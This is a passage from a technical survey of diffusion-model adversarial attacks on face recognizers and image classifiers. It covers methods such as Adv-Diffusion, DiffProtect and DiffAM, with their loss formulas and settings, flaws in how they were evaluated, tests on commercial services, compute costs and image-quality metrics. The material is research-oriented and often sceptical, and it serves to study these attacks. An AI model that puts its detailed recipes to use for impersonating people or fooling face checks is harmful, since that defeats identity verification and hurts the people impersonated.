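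$$z^*_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{\hat z_0}F\bigl(\mathcal{D}(\hat z_0),\,x_{\text{target}}\bigr).$$

Here $F$ is the similarity that the surrogate recognizers compute between the decoded clean-image estimate and the target's photograph, $\Sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise in that step, and $s$ is 300. If $\Sigma_t$ is 0.001 and a gradient entry is 0.1, the corresponding latent value moves by 0.03. The formula resembles AdvDiff's but uses a similarity instead of a label's log-probability. Like ScoreAdv's version for faces, it uses the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image.

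The push applies to the whole latent, including the central face. The facial features stay in place only because the inpainting model tends to restore the features it was given. Removing the conditioning on those features raised success on IR152 from 53.4% to 59.1%, but it also raised FID from 15.3 to 55.2. Keeping the push at full strength throughout, instead of letting it shrink with $\Sigma_t$, raised success to 71.1% and FID to 62.4.

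The main tests used 1,000 photographs each from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and FFHQ, a set of faces from Flickr. Decheng Liu and colleagues attacked each of four recognizers using the other three as surrogates. On CelebA-HQ, success ranged from 36.8% on FaceNet to 84.1% on IRSE50, 7 to 9 points higher than MI-FGSM with a pixel budget of 8/255. Starting from much more noise raised success on FaceNet to 46.6%. On FFHQ, the same change raised FID from 18.1 to 45.5 and visibly changed hair and hats.

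Some of the image quality figures are doubtful. The pixel attacks have an average PSNR of 27.6 to 28.9 decibels on CelebA-HQ, but if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of the full range, the PSNR must be at least 30.1. Resizing or compression may have lowered the scores. Adv-Diffusion scores 29.0 in one table and 22.0 in another, for what seems to be the same setting.

In a study with 27 people, Adv-Diffusion's pictures received 65.6% of the votes when compared with those of MI-FGSM and a GAN attack. The participants were asked to judge signs of tampering and general quality, but not whether the altered picture still showed the same person, even though the method is meant to preserve identity.

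### Changing expression and face shape

DiffProtect uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph into two codes. An encoder produces a semantic code $z$ for broad features such as expression and face shape. DDIM inversion, with $z$ as a condition, then finds the initial noise $x_T$ that holds the remaining detail. The attack leaves $x_T$ alone and searches for a new semantic code that minimises

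$$\sum_{g}\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(g(I_p),g(I_t)\bigr)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(M(I_p),M(I)\bigr).$$

The first term sums over the surrogate recognizers $g$ and falls as the protected picture $I_p$ becomes more similar to the target's photograph $I_t$. In the second term, $M$ labels each pixel as skin, hair, nose and so on, and the cross-entropy penalises labels that differ from those of the original photograph $I$. Each number in the code may change by at most 0.03. Each of the 50 rounds changes a number by 0.0012, so reaching the limit takes 25 rounds in one direction.

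With $\lambda=0$, the protected face sometimes takes on the target's shape. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduces this and improves FID on CelebA-HQ from 27.6 to 24.4, but lowers the success rate on IRSE50 from 78.4% to 67.7%. The protected images keep a higher success rate than those of earlier methods after blurring, heavy JPEG compression and purification with DiffPure.

Jiang Liu and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to compare each of 50 photographs with its altered version and rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the two were to show the same person.

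| Limit on the change to the code | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 8.9 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The researchers chose 0.03 as a good compromise. But the rating has already dropped by almost two points at that value, so some of the attack's success may come from faces that look less like the people they depict. A rating for pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person would show how serious a score of 7.0 is.

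### Adding makeup

An attacker can use makeup to change a face visibly because people seldom find makeup suspicious. DiffAM copies the makeup from a reference photograph. A written prompt such as "purple lipstick" is too vague to control the shade and position, so Sun and colleagues first remove the makeup from the photograph in order to describe it.

1. Invert the reference photograph $y$ and fine-tune a diffusion model until it produces the same face without makeup, $\hat y$. The loss compares the change in the picture with the change from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup", both measured with CLIP.
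2. Reverse that change. With $E$ for CLIP's image encoder, $E(y)-E(\hat y)$ is the direction that adds this particular makeup.
3. Fine-tune a second diffusion model so that the step from a user's photograph $x$ to the protected picture $x'$ points the same way, while surrogate recognizers match $x'$ to the target person.

The makeup loss in the last stage has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}}=1-\cos\bigl(E(x')-E(x),\;E(y)-E(\hat y)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{px}}=\lVert x'-HM(x',y)\rVert.$$

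The first controls the kind of change but not its strength. For the second, $HM$ recolours three facial regions of $x'$ to match the reference's colour distribution, which sets how dark the lipstick should be. The full loss also includes the average cosine distance to the target over three surrogate models, and LPIPS and pixel penalties for departing from $x$.

Unlike the two earlier methods, DiffAM changes the weights of the diffusion model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200 CelebA-HQ photographs and tested it on 1,000 from the same dataset and 332 from LADN, a makeup dataset. They used one photograph of each target for the attack and a different one for the test, so success could not depend on a single picture. On average across both datasets and four recognizers, 77.9% of the protected pictures matched the target.

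The method inverts photographs only slightly toward noise, because makeup is fine detail, which appears late in denoising. Inverting more than three times as far altered facial features and raised FID (lower is better) from 26.1 to 47.3. The choice of makeup made little difference: success rates ranged from 76.0% to 79.1% across five reference styles.

### Newer attacks and a common scoreboard

Later papers report higher success rates. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), or DiffAIM, again uses guidance during denoising. It pulls the face toward the target identity and adds a penalty that preserves facial structure.

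Ahmadieh and Karimian instead train a small LoRA for each pair of source and target faces. In each of 45 rounds, they add noise to the source's latent, let the diffusion model make one clean-image estimate, and update the LoRA from the surrogates' gradients. Two of the three terms in their loss, averaged over the surrogates, are

$$[\tau-\cos(e,e_{\text{target}})]_+\quad\text{and}\quad[\cos(e,e_{\text{source}})-m]_+,$$

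where $e$ is the altered picture's embedding, $\tau$ is the threshold, $m$ is a small margin, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For the altered photograph of Alice at $(4,-1)$, the first term is already zero because the similarity to Bob exceeds 0.241. The second still penalises the similarity of 0.92 to Alice. This should help with avoidance, although the published success rates don't measure it. The third term makes the embedding move in the direction from source to target.

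The table gives each paper's own impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ, in percent, for recognizers left out of the attack.

| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Diffusion | 53.3 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 73.0 | 15.5 |
| DiffProtect | 60.3 | 78.4 | not tested | 77.9 | 27.6 |
| DiffAM | 63.1 | 92.0 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 26.1 |
| DiffAttack (2026) | 89.5 | 93.7 | 62.6 | 95.0 | 27.6 |

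The rows are only roughly comparable. DiffProtect used two surrogates instead of three, the target people differ, and the last FID is not specific to CelebA-HQ. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that two papers' results for the same older attack differ by up to 23.7 points on one recognizer, even though both papers used the same dataset and stated the same thresholds.

In Ahmadieh and Karimian's own comparison, their method averages 84.9% and DiffAIM averages 82.9%. DiffAIM scores higher on FaceNet on both datasets, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ. Their method's FaceNet result is 62.63% on both, which may be a copying error, since an exact match is unlikely. The two-point lead is therefore weak evidence of progress, though the gain over 2023 methods is much larger.

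### Whole photographs and borrowed thresholds

A more serious problem affects nearly all of these numbers. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues examined, mostly by reading the released code, how thirteen methods for protecting or attacking faces were evaluated. A deployed recognition system finds the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions, and crops out the rest. The code for Adv-Diffusion, DiffProtect and DiffAM skips this alignment and instead shrinks the whole photograph to the network's input size.

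Ten of the thirteen methods also use the four thresholds listed earlier, which researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021. On aligned faces, these thresholds wrongly accept 0.8% to 2.0% of pairs, reasonably close to the intended 1%. On whole photographs, they wrongly accept 2.3% to 5.4%, because shared backgrounds and framing make different people's embeddings more alike. For MobileFace, the threshold on whole photographs should be 0.402 instead of 0.302, so an altered picture with a similarity of 0.35 to the target counts as a success when it should count as a failure.

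The original papers contain weak evidence of this. In the Adv-Diffusion tests, MobileFace matched 14.8% of unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs to the target. The tests used only five target people, so chance resemblance could explain part of the excess over 1%, but the difference is in the expected direction.

Parlayıcı and colleagues then ran DiffAM's released code. With the usual thresholds, 31.6% of the pictures it generated matched the target, compared with 75.8% in the original paper. DiffAM's own scoring program gave nearly the same result on the new pictures, so the gap must come from how the pictures were made. Using all five reference makeups closed only 15% of the gap. With corrected thresholds, success fell to 14.7% on whole photographs and was about 23% on aligned faces.

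This is strong evidence that DiffAM's published rate is higher than what a user of the released code would get. It does not show how far the rates for Adv-Diffusion and DiffProtect would fall, but those rates depend on the same thresholds and treatment of photographs.

One result from Parlayıcı and colleagues favours DiffAM. When they shifted the positions at which the recognizer samples the photograph by half an output pixel, DiffAM lost only 1.2 points, while MI-FGSM lost up to 55.5 points in avoidance tests. Unlike many pixel attacks, DiffAM's makeup evidently does not depend on one exact alignment of pixels.

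### Commercial services and printed faces

In most of these papers, the "black-box" target is a public network that the researchers didn't use to generate the images. They also sent images to commercial services, but mostly reported average confidence scores (0 to 100) instead of success rates.

- DiffProtect's pictures averaged 62.8 on Face++ for CelebA-HQ and 58.0 for FFHQ.
- DiffAM's averaged about 70 on Face++ and 50 on Aliyun. On Tencent's service, the averages for the two datasets were 48.3 and 38.6. Sun and colleagues used 100 photographs from each dataset.
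- Ahmadieh and Karimian give Face++ scores only for example pictures, including 76.6 and 76.1.

In these tests, systems the researchers could not inspect scored the altered faces as more similar to the target. The tests don't show how often a service would accept the match, because an average score of 70 could come from many near-misses or from a mix of clear successes and failures.

Parlayıcı and colleagues applied thresholds in avoidance tests with pixel attacks. In their laboratory test on whole photographs, 72% of MI-FGSM's pictures avoided a match, compared with 13.0% on aligned faces. The rate was 13.1% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon Rekognition at the threshold Amazon documents for a match. Tests on aligned faces therefore seem to predict commercial results much better than tests on whole photographs, though the success rate of diffusion attacks might fall less than MI-FGSM's did.

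There is even less evidence from printed pictures. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) explains that gradient-based attacks are hard to use in the physical world because they need precise control of the input, which a camera doesn't allow. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) uses a diffusion model to refine patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 6% of each face photograph, but it adds them digitally and measures the change in cosine similarity. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* tested printed patches that people wore in front of a camera, and these fooled the recognizer ArcFace, but the patches were built from simple blobs, without a diffusion model. Xue and colleagues' printed diffusion patches worked on ordinary objects rather than faces.

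### When the recognizer changes

A company that copies a protected photograph can keep it and try every new recognizer on it, and the person who posted the photograph cannot change that copy. *Fawkes* (2020) raised an early form of this objection, noting that protection built for one network fails once the company updates that network.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the objection on Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. Both tools alter the photographs a company collects, so that the company's recognizer later fails to recognize ordinary photographs of the same person. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a recognizer released eight months later. LowKey failed against a recognizer based on CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. A company need not wait for a newer recognizer, because it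 can run the public tools on other people's photographs and train on the results. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a recognizer this way, and it resisted both tools.

Diffusion methods such as DiffAM apply at a different stage, when the altered photograph is itself the picture to be identified. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this kind of attack normally favours the attacker, who can adapt to whatever system is in place. Someone trying to pass a face check today has that advantage, but someone who posted a protected photograph last year does not. The objection therefore applies to photograph protection, even though the 2021 experiments tested a different technique.

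More recent evidence suggests that updating a recognizer weakens protection but doesn't always end it. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested avoidance with aligned faces on three newer recognizers that had not been used in the attacks. A pixel attack that concentrates its changes on the face succeeded 86.0% of the time on the four older networks and 35.1% on the newer ones. When the attack took alignment into account from the start, the rates were 98.2% and 83.9%. These results show that protection can transfer to a newer recognizer, and that this depends heavily on how the protection was built, but they don't show how well DiffAM or DiffProtect would transfer.

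A tracker can also update its stored photographs without changing its network. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) describes a system that adds each newly identified photograph of a person to its collection, and reports that this significantly weakens the protection that existing methods provide. Moving every protected photograph toward the same target could make the problem worse. Two pictures of Alice that both resemble Bob to the recognizer also resemble each other, so identifying one gives the tracker a better reference for finding the other.

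## What does each method control, and what does it cost per image?

Attacks on faces and attacks on classifiers steer a diffusion model in the same few ways, but they need very different amounts of computing. The computing needed per image depends mainly on how often the attack runs the diffusion network and whether it also backpropagates through the network.

The table covers the main attacks on classifiers. Times marked "L40" come from Chen, Cheng and colleagues, who ran several attacks on the same NVIDIA L40 GPU, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate or victim. "None" in the last column means the attacker runs every classifier on their own machine. A cell is empty where there is no comparable figure.

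| Method | Starts from | What the attack changes | What it preserves or limits | Access | Gradient through the sampler | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) | Victim queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | Noise | Latent at each step, initial noise | Requested class | Victim's gradients | No | 9.2 (AdvDiff tests) | | None |
| AdvDiffuser | Noise or photograph | Predicted images during sampling | Key regions of the photograph | Victim's gradients | No | 38.6 (AdvDiff tests) | | None |
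| Diff-PGD | Photograph | Pixels | Budget of 16/255 | Victim's gradients | Yes, 3 steps | | | None |
| SD-NAE | Noise | Embedding of the class word | Initial noise | Victim's gradients | Yes | | | None |
| One-step shortcut | Noise | Initial noise | Shift of at most 0.1 | Victim's gradients | 1 of 30 steps | | | None |
| NatADiff | Noise | Latent at each step | True class, named in both prompts | Surrogate's gradients | One step at a time | 90.3 (L40) | | None |
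| DiffAttack | Photograph | Latent a quarter of the way to noise | Layout, through self-attention maps | Surrogate's gradients | Yes, 5 steps | 29.9 (RTX 3090), 18.3 (L40) | 14.1 | None |
| ACA | Photograph | Fully noised latent | Caption, shift of at most 0.1 | Surrogate's gradients | No | 115.3 (L40) | | None |
| SCA | Photograph | Fully noised latent | Stored noise, detailed description | Surrogate's gradients | No, estimated by resampling | 9.85 (SCA tests) | | None |
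| APA, approximate gradient | Photograph | Fully noised latent, last ten steps | Weights fitted to the photograph | Surrogate's gradients | No | 87.3 (L40) | | None |
| APA, full gradient | Photograph | Fully noised latent, all ten steps | Weights fitted to the photograph | Surrogate's gradients | Yes, 10 steps | 82.9 (L40) | | None |
| IDATA | Photograph | Smooth part of a latent 40% of the way to noise | Fine detail of the latent | Surrogate's gradients | Yes, 20 steps | | 13.1 | None |
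| LTA | Photograph | Clean latent | Penalty on large pixel changes | Surrogate's gradients | No sampler | | | None |
| Latent query search | Photograph | Latent after each step | True class, shift of at most 0.1 per search | Victim's scores | No | 10.3 or 12.2 (L40) | | 360 or 720 |
| ASA | Photograph | Written editing instruction | Main object | Victim's scores | No | | | At most 100 |
| Latent-HSJA | Photograph | Inverted latent | No fixed limit | Victim's labels | No | 50.8 (L40) | | 360 |
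| AdvDiffEdit | Photograph | Random noise added to the latent | Cap on the noise level | Victim's labels | No | | | About 1,000 |

Avoiding a gradient through the sampler saves memory, but the attack can still be slow. ACA avoids this gradient but takes six times as long as DiffAttack on the same GPU. Its search runs ten rounds of 50 denoising steps, while DiffAttack runs 30 rounds of 5. The full-gradient version of APA is slightly faster than the approximate version because it uses 10 steps instead of 50.

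### DiffAttack and pixel attacks

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on one RTX 3090. It took 29.9 seconds and used 14,083 MB of memory for a 224-by-224-pixel image. MI-FGSM, a simple pixel attack, took 0.2 seconds and used 302 MB, so DiffAttack needed about 150 times as much time and 47 times as much memory.

Some attacks without a diffusion model are slow too. PerC-AL, which alters pixels while limiting the colour difference people perceive, took 44.8 seconds because it runs for 1,000 rounds. Natural Color Fool took 18.6 seconds. Neither needed more than 374 MB of memory, so DiffAttack is unusual in its memory use, which grows with the number of denoising steps the gradient passes through.

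The speed gap between DiffAttack and the pixel attack PI-FGSM was wider in later tests, although Chen and colleagues had expected better software for diffusion models to narrow it. DiffAttack took about 50 times as long as PI-FGSM on the RTX 3090. In the later tests, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, it took about 200 times as long on the L40 and 270 times as long on a newer Blackwell GPU. DiffAttack itself got faster, taking 10.9 seconds on the Blackwell, but PI-FGSM sped up much more, to 0.04 seconds. The two teams may have used different code, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

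DiffAttack's half a minute per image hardly matters to someone preparing a single picture in advance, but it matters more for defense. Chen and colleagues suggest adding DiffAttack's pictures to a classifier's training data. Altering each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs once would take about 443 days on one RTX 3090, compared with three days for MI-FGSM. Adversarial training normally makes new examples throughout training, which would multiply both figures.

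### Why AdvDiff is cheaper

Dai and colleagues reported these times in their 2024 paper:

- AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds, or 9.6 for the untargeted version.
- Latent search with a GAN took 11.2 seconds with BigGAN and 10.4 with the older SAGAN.
- DiffAttack took 28.2 seconds.
- AdvDiffuser took 38.6 seconds, in their own implementation.
- AutoAttack, the set of pixel attacks, took 0.5 seconds.

AdvDiff never backpropagates through the diffusion model. At a guided step, it computes the classifier's gradient on the current image and adds it to the sample. It can then discard the activations, since no later calculation uses them. DiffAttack has to keep the activations of all five steps until the image is finished, then backpropagate through those steps, and it does this 30 times.

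DiffAttack runs 30 rounds of 5 denoising steps, or 150 steps in total. With two noise predictions per step, that requires 300 forward passes and 300 backward passes through the diffusion network. A 200-step AdvDiff run requires 400 forward passes and no backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, AdvDiff uses roughly a third less compute than DiffAttack.

However, AdvDiff's pseudocode repeats the run five times on ImageNet, which would bring the total to 2,000 forward passes, more than DiffAttack's 600 passes in both directions. The paper doesn't specify the GPU or whether the 9.2 seconds cover one run or all five. The two attacks also use different diffusion models. Skipping backpropagation reduces the computation in each step, but these figures don't show that it accounts for the whole threefold difference in time.

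Dai and colleagues list slow generation as a limitation of AdvDiff compared with GAN-based models, although in their own timings it was faster than both GAN searches. Both can be true if the limitation refers to generating an ordinary picture, which takes a GAN one pass and a diffusion model many. A latent search runs the GAN repeatedly, so its time depends on how many rounds the researchers allow, and AdvDiff's lead of one or two seconds could disappear with a different limit.

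### Training cost and cost per image

BIA was the fastest attack in Chen and colleagues' tests, at 0.01 seconds and 242 MB. It trains a GAN generator to turn any photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. That time excludes training, because Chen and colleagues used a generator that BIA's developers had already trained.

If training takes $C$ seconds, the generator saves time overall once the attacker has made more than

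$$n=\frac{C}{29.9-0.01}$$

pictures that would otherwise have come from DiffAttack. For a training time of ten hours, chosen only as an example, $n$ is about 1,200. The attacker may also have to train again for each new surrogate. For GAP, an older method without published weights, Chen and colleagues trained four generators to cover two surrogates and two versions of the method.

DiffAttack and AdvDiff use pretrained diffusion models and need no further training to target a new classifier. BigGAN latent search doesn't either, so its 11.2 seconds per image are more comparable to AdvDiff's 9.2 than to BIA's 0.01.

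Some diffusion attacks train something for every image. APA fits a LoRA to each photograph, and ACA adjusts the empty prompt for each one. This training should count toward the time per image, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues include it in their timings. DiffAM, the makeup method for faces, is fine-tuned once for each combination of target person and makeup, and can then be applied to many photographs.

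### Queries and seconds

More queries don't always add much computing time. With a budget of 360 queries, the latent search by Chen, Cheng and colleagues took 10.3 seconds on the L40. Doubling the budget added only 1.9 seconds, since each query needs one pass through the decoder and one through the classifier. Most of the time probably goes into inverting the photograph and adjusting the empty prompt, which the attack does once.

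Adding the search over prompt embeddings raised the time to 22.4 seconds, even though that version uses at most 665 queries, because each prompt query also needs a new noise prediction. Latent-HSJA took 50.8 seconds for 360 queries because it fully denoises every candidate before sending it to the victim classifier. The latent search slows down in the same way if it uses all its queries on the inverted latent, taking 39.8 seconds on the Blackwell GPU instead of 6.4.

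These times assume that the victim runs on the attacker's own machine. Against an online service, the request limit can add far more time than the GPU computation. On the free tier of Azure Face, 720 queries take 36 minutes, so it hardly matters that Latent-HSJA needs 95.1 seconds of computing on the L40 and the latent search only 12.2.

### Newer ways to save memory

Reversible steps cut the peak memory of IDATA, an attack by Yi Pan and colleagues, from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB RTX 3090. IDATA backpropagates through 20 steps in slightly less memory than DiffAttack used for 5. The paper doesn't report time per image, so it is unclear how much the extra network passes slow the attack.

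Dou and colleagues timed a single gradient computation on an A100 GPU, which is only part of the work of generating an image. At the rates they measured on a latent diffusion model, the 30 updates of their attack would take 57 seconds with the one-step shortcut, nearly 9 minutes with *AdjointDPM* and nearly 14 minutes with DOODL. The shortcut reduces memory use by only 35% to 45%, so it helps more when time is limited than when GPU memory is.

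### Why the times do not form a ranking

A new GPU doesn't speed up every attack equally, so no single factor converts times from one machine to another, and even the order of the attacks can change. In the tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, NatADiff took 90.3 seconds on the L40, while the two versions of APA took 87.3 and 82.9. On the Blackwell, NatADiff was faster than both, at 41.4 seconds compared with 47.8 and 46.6.

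Users can also choose the number of steps and rounds. Chen and colleagues settled on 30 rounds for DiffAttack as a compromise, because more rounds made the attack stronger but slower and lowered image quality. Someone who ran 15 rounds could report a much shorter time for DiffAttack, but the attack would be weaker.

Stopping rules have a similar effect. AdvDiff's pseudocode continues after a success, while NatADiff stops at the first one. This may be why NatADiff took 79.9 seconds on the L40 with ViT-B as the surrogate, ten seconds less than with ResNet-50, although most of the other attacks took slightly longer with ViT-B. The query search gives clearer evidence. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues spent all the queries on the inverted latent and raised the limit on changes from 0.1 to 0.15, the average time fell from 56.4 to 46.5 seconds. Each query takes the same time under either limit, so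 the average probably fell because more searches succeeded early and stopped.

For an attacker who can use any photograph, the time per successful picture is more useful than the time per attempt. Against ResNet-50 on the L40, the 360-query search takes 10.3 seconds per attempt and leaves the classifier with 21.1% accuracy, so each misclassified picture takes about 13.1 seconds. The 720-query search takes 13.6 seconds by the same measure. Adding guidance toward the runner-up class to the shorter search lowers its time to 12.0 seconds but raises FID by about three points. An attacker who needs one particular photograph to work can't switch to another, so the longer search is worth its two extra seconds.

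## Are the images better than those of GAN-based attacks?

Diffusion attacks take more computing time than earlier GAN attacks, which would be easier to justify if the diffusion images were better. But papers use "GAN-based attack" for two different methods. The first is latent search, the 2018 method of Song, Kushman and colleagues. It makes images from scratch, as AdvDiff does, so those two are natural to compare. The second is a perturbation generator, such as BIA, which an attacker trains in advance to add small pixel changes to photographs. DiffAttack also alters photographs, so it is more naturally compared with these generators.

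The diffusion attacks score better in both comparisons. But much of AdvDiff's lead comes from the image generator it builds on, and the usual scores are unreliable for images designed to fool a neural network.

### AdvDiff and latent search

Dai and colleagues compared the pictures from attacks on ImageNet with those that the same generators make without an attack. SAGAN and BigGAN are GANs, and LDM is the latent diffusion model used for the last five rows. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to a generated one.

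| Pictures | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, no attack | 41.9 | 26.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SAGAN, latent search | 52.8 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| BigGAN, no attack | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| BigGAN, latent search | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| LDM, no attack | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
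| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The FID of targeted AdvDiff is 9.2 points lower (better) than that of BigGAN search, but LDM's FID was already 7.0 points lower than BigGAN's before any attack. AdvDiff and BigGAN search each raised their own generator's FID by just under a third, though AdvDiff's increase was smaller in points (3.9 compared with 6.1). It isn't obvious whether the proportional or the absolute increase is the right measure.

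The specific generator can matter more than whether it is a GAN or a diffusion model. BigGAN search beats SAGAN search by 27 points, three times AdvDiff's lead over BigGAN search. AdvDiffuser uses a diffusion model, but its FID is slightly worse than that of BigGAN search.

The FID of untargeted AdvDiff is only 2.6 points better than that of BigGAN search. AdvDiff raised its generator's FID by 10.5 points, while latent search raised BigGAN's by 6.1, so AdvDiff is still better only because LDM started with a much lower FID. The untargeted version is also the one that transfers well to other classifiers, so an attacker who needs transfer loses most of the advantage in image quality.

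A better base generator still helps the attacker, and FID may understate how much. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, showed more than 1,000 people pictures one at a time and asked whether each was real or generated. The generated pictures came from 41 generators, with no attack applied. On ImageNet, people made more mistakes about diffusion pictures than about GAN pictures, although the GANs often had the lower (better) FID. On faces, the two kinds of generator were about equally convincing.

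Dai and colleagues also scored the images with BRISQUE and TRES, two programs that rate each image on its own, without a reference image. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, BigGAN search scored 19.4 and targeted AdvDiff 18.1. On TRES, where higher is better, BigGAN search scored 80.3 and targeted AdvDiff 82.1. BigGAN search beat DiffAttack on both measures and beat untargeted AdvDiff on TRES. By these ratings, images from a GAN search are about as clean as those from diffusion attacks.

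The gap is large only on scores that compare each picture with a reference. AdvDiff has an LPIPS distance of 0.03, while BigGAN search has one of 0.50. The reference is presumably the picture that the same random input produces without an attack. If so, AdvDiff hardly changes its pictures. Dai and colleagues conclude that latent search often produces pictures that are good but show the wrong thing.

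That reading is plausible, but AutoAttack's LPIPS of 0.72 in the same comparison looks too high for a pixel budget of 8/255. Chen and colleagues measured at most 0.37 on ImageNet photographs for two pixel attacks with twice that budget. Some pictures may have been paired with the wrong references, which could have inflated BigGAN's distance too.

### Does the picture still show the right class?

The best evidence on flipped labels comes from handwritten digits. Twenty people marked AdvDiff's digits as showing the wrong number in 102 of 1,000 judgements, compared with 425 for the GAN search.

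On an ordinary LeNet-5 classifier, the GAN search succeeded 88.5% of the time and AdvDiff 94.2%. If the digits in the test were typical successes, removing the flipped ones lowers these rates to about 51% and 85%, which widens AdvDiff's lead from about 6 points to about 34.

The exact figures are less certain than they seem from the 1,000 judgements. Dai and colleagues used five digits per class from each method, so the participants probably all saw the same 50 digits from each method, and one odd digit could affect 20 judgements. In 2018, Song, Kushman and colleagues had far fewer failures with their own GAN search, which used an auxiliary classifier to keep each digit in its requested class. Dai and colleagues say only that GAN search raises the victim's loss. If their version had no auxiliary classifier, that would help explain the flipped digits.

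They offer a more general reason to expect flipped labels from GANs. A GAN's generator is trained only on ordinary random vectors, never on ones that a classifier's gradient has moved. The vector is also small compared with the picture, so a modest shift can change the picture's whole content. AdvDiff makes many slight changes to a much larger array and keeps guiding it toward the requested class at each step. The argument makes sense, but it applies most strongly when the search moves the vector a long way.

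For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues show examples of mushroom images that turned into the target class, but don't say how many did. The search also lowered BigGAN's precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and raised its recall from 0.21 to 0.35, which they take as signs of poor quality and flipped labels.

Neither measure uses labels, however, so a clear image of a teapot counts as close to real photographs even if the attacker asked for a mushroom. Recall can also rise because the images have become more varied, and BigGAN's images had plenty of room to do so. For SAGAN, precision rose under attack, which is the opposite of what we would expect from this explanation. The evidence for flipped labels on ImageNet therefore comes mostly from the example images.

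### What Inception Score and FID miss

AdvDiff's most impressive result is its Inception Score, which fell by only 11% from LDM's, while BigGAN's fell by 48%. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ gives the label probabilities that the Inception network assigns to one picture, $p(y)$ is their average over the set, and KL measures how far apart the two are.

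Suppose a set of images covers 1,000 classes equally. If Inception gives every image a single label with probability 1, the set's Inception Score is 1,000. If it splits the probability evenly between two labels for every image, the score is 500, even if anyone would recognise what the images show. But if it labels the mushrooms as teapots and the teapots as mushrooms, each with probability 1, the score doesn't fall.

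Dai and colleagues acknowledge that transfer affects the score. Targeted AdvDiff images, made against ResNet-50, fooled Inception v3 only 14.9% of the time, versus 35.3% for BigGAN search. Untargeted AdvDiff images fooled it 42.7% of the time, and their score fell by 43%, nearly as much as BigGAN's. So part of targeted AdvDiff's high score may reflect a weak attack on Inception. But this can't fully explain it, because AdvDiffuser fooled Inception v3 only 20.0% of the time and still lost 46% of its score.

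An attacker who targets Inception directly can make both measures meaningless. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, changed ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to see. One set of changes cut the Inception Score from 250.7 to 2.9. Another raised the FID between the changed photographs and the originals from 0 to about 7,900. They also made pictures that look like random noise but had an Inception Score of 136.8 in one case and an FID of 1.05 in another.

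Attacks on ResNet-50 affect Inception only indirectly, so they should distort the scores much less. But the experiment shows that good images can get bad scores. In a test closer to a latent search, Alfarra and colleagues also shifted the latents of StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces, and a set of images with obvious artifacts got a better FID than a more natural set. Computing FID with an adversarially trained Inception network made it harder to manipulate, but neither the AdvDiff nor the DiffAttack paper reports that version.

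FID has another weakness here, because it compares whole sets. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it reduces to

$$(\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}})^2+(\sigma_{\text{real}}-\sigma_{\text{gen}})^2.$$

If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real pictures, an attack that raises it by 0.5 in every picture gives a distance of 0.25. An attack that raises it by 0.5 in a random half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest leaves the mean at 0 and increases the standard deviation to 1.118, which gives a distance of only 0.014. Both attacks change each picture by the same amount, but the first distance is 18 times the second.

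FID can also overlook flipped labels entirely. If as many mushrooms become teapots as teapots become mushrooms, the set as a whole hasn't changed.

### DiffAttack and perturbation generators

Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with four perturbation generators: GAP, CDA, BIA and TSAA. One version of GAP, the universal version, adds the same pattern to every photograph, and the other makes a new pattern for each. DA and RN are variants of BIA. Accuracy is in percent, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8, and the ten classifiers label about 89% of them correctly.

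| Surrogate | Attack | Ten other classifiers | Inception v3 | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | GAP, universal | 71.2 | 56.9 | 100.6 | 0.178 |
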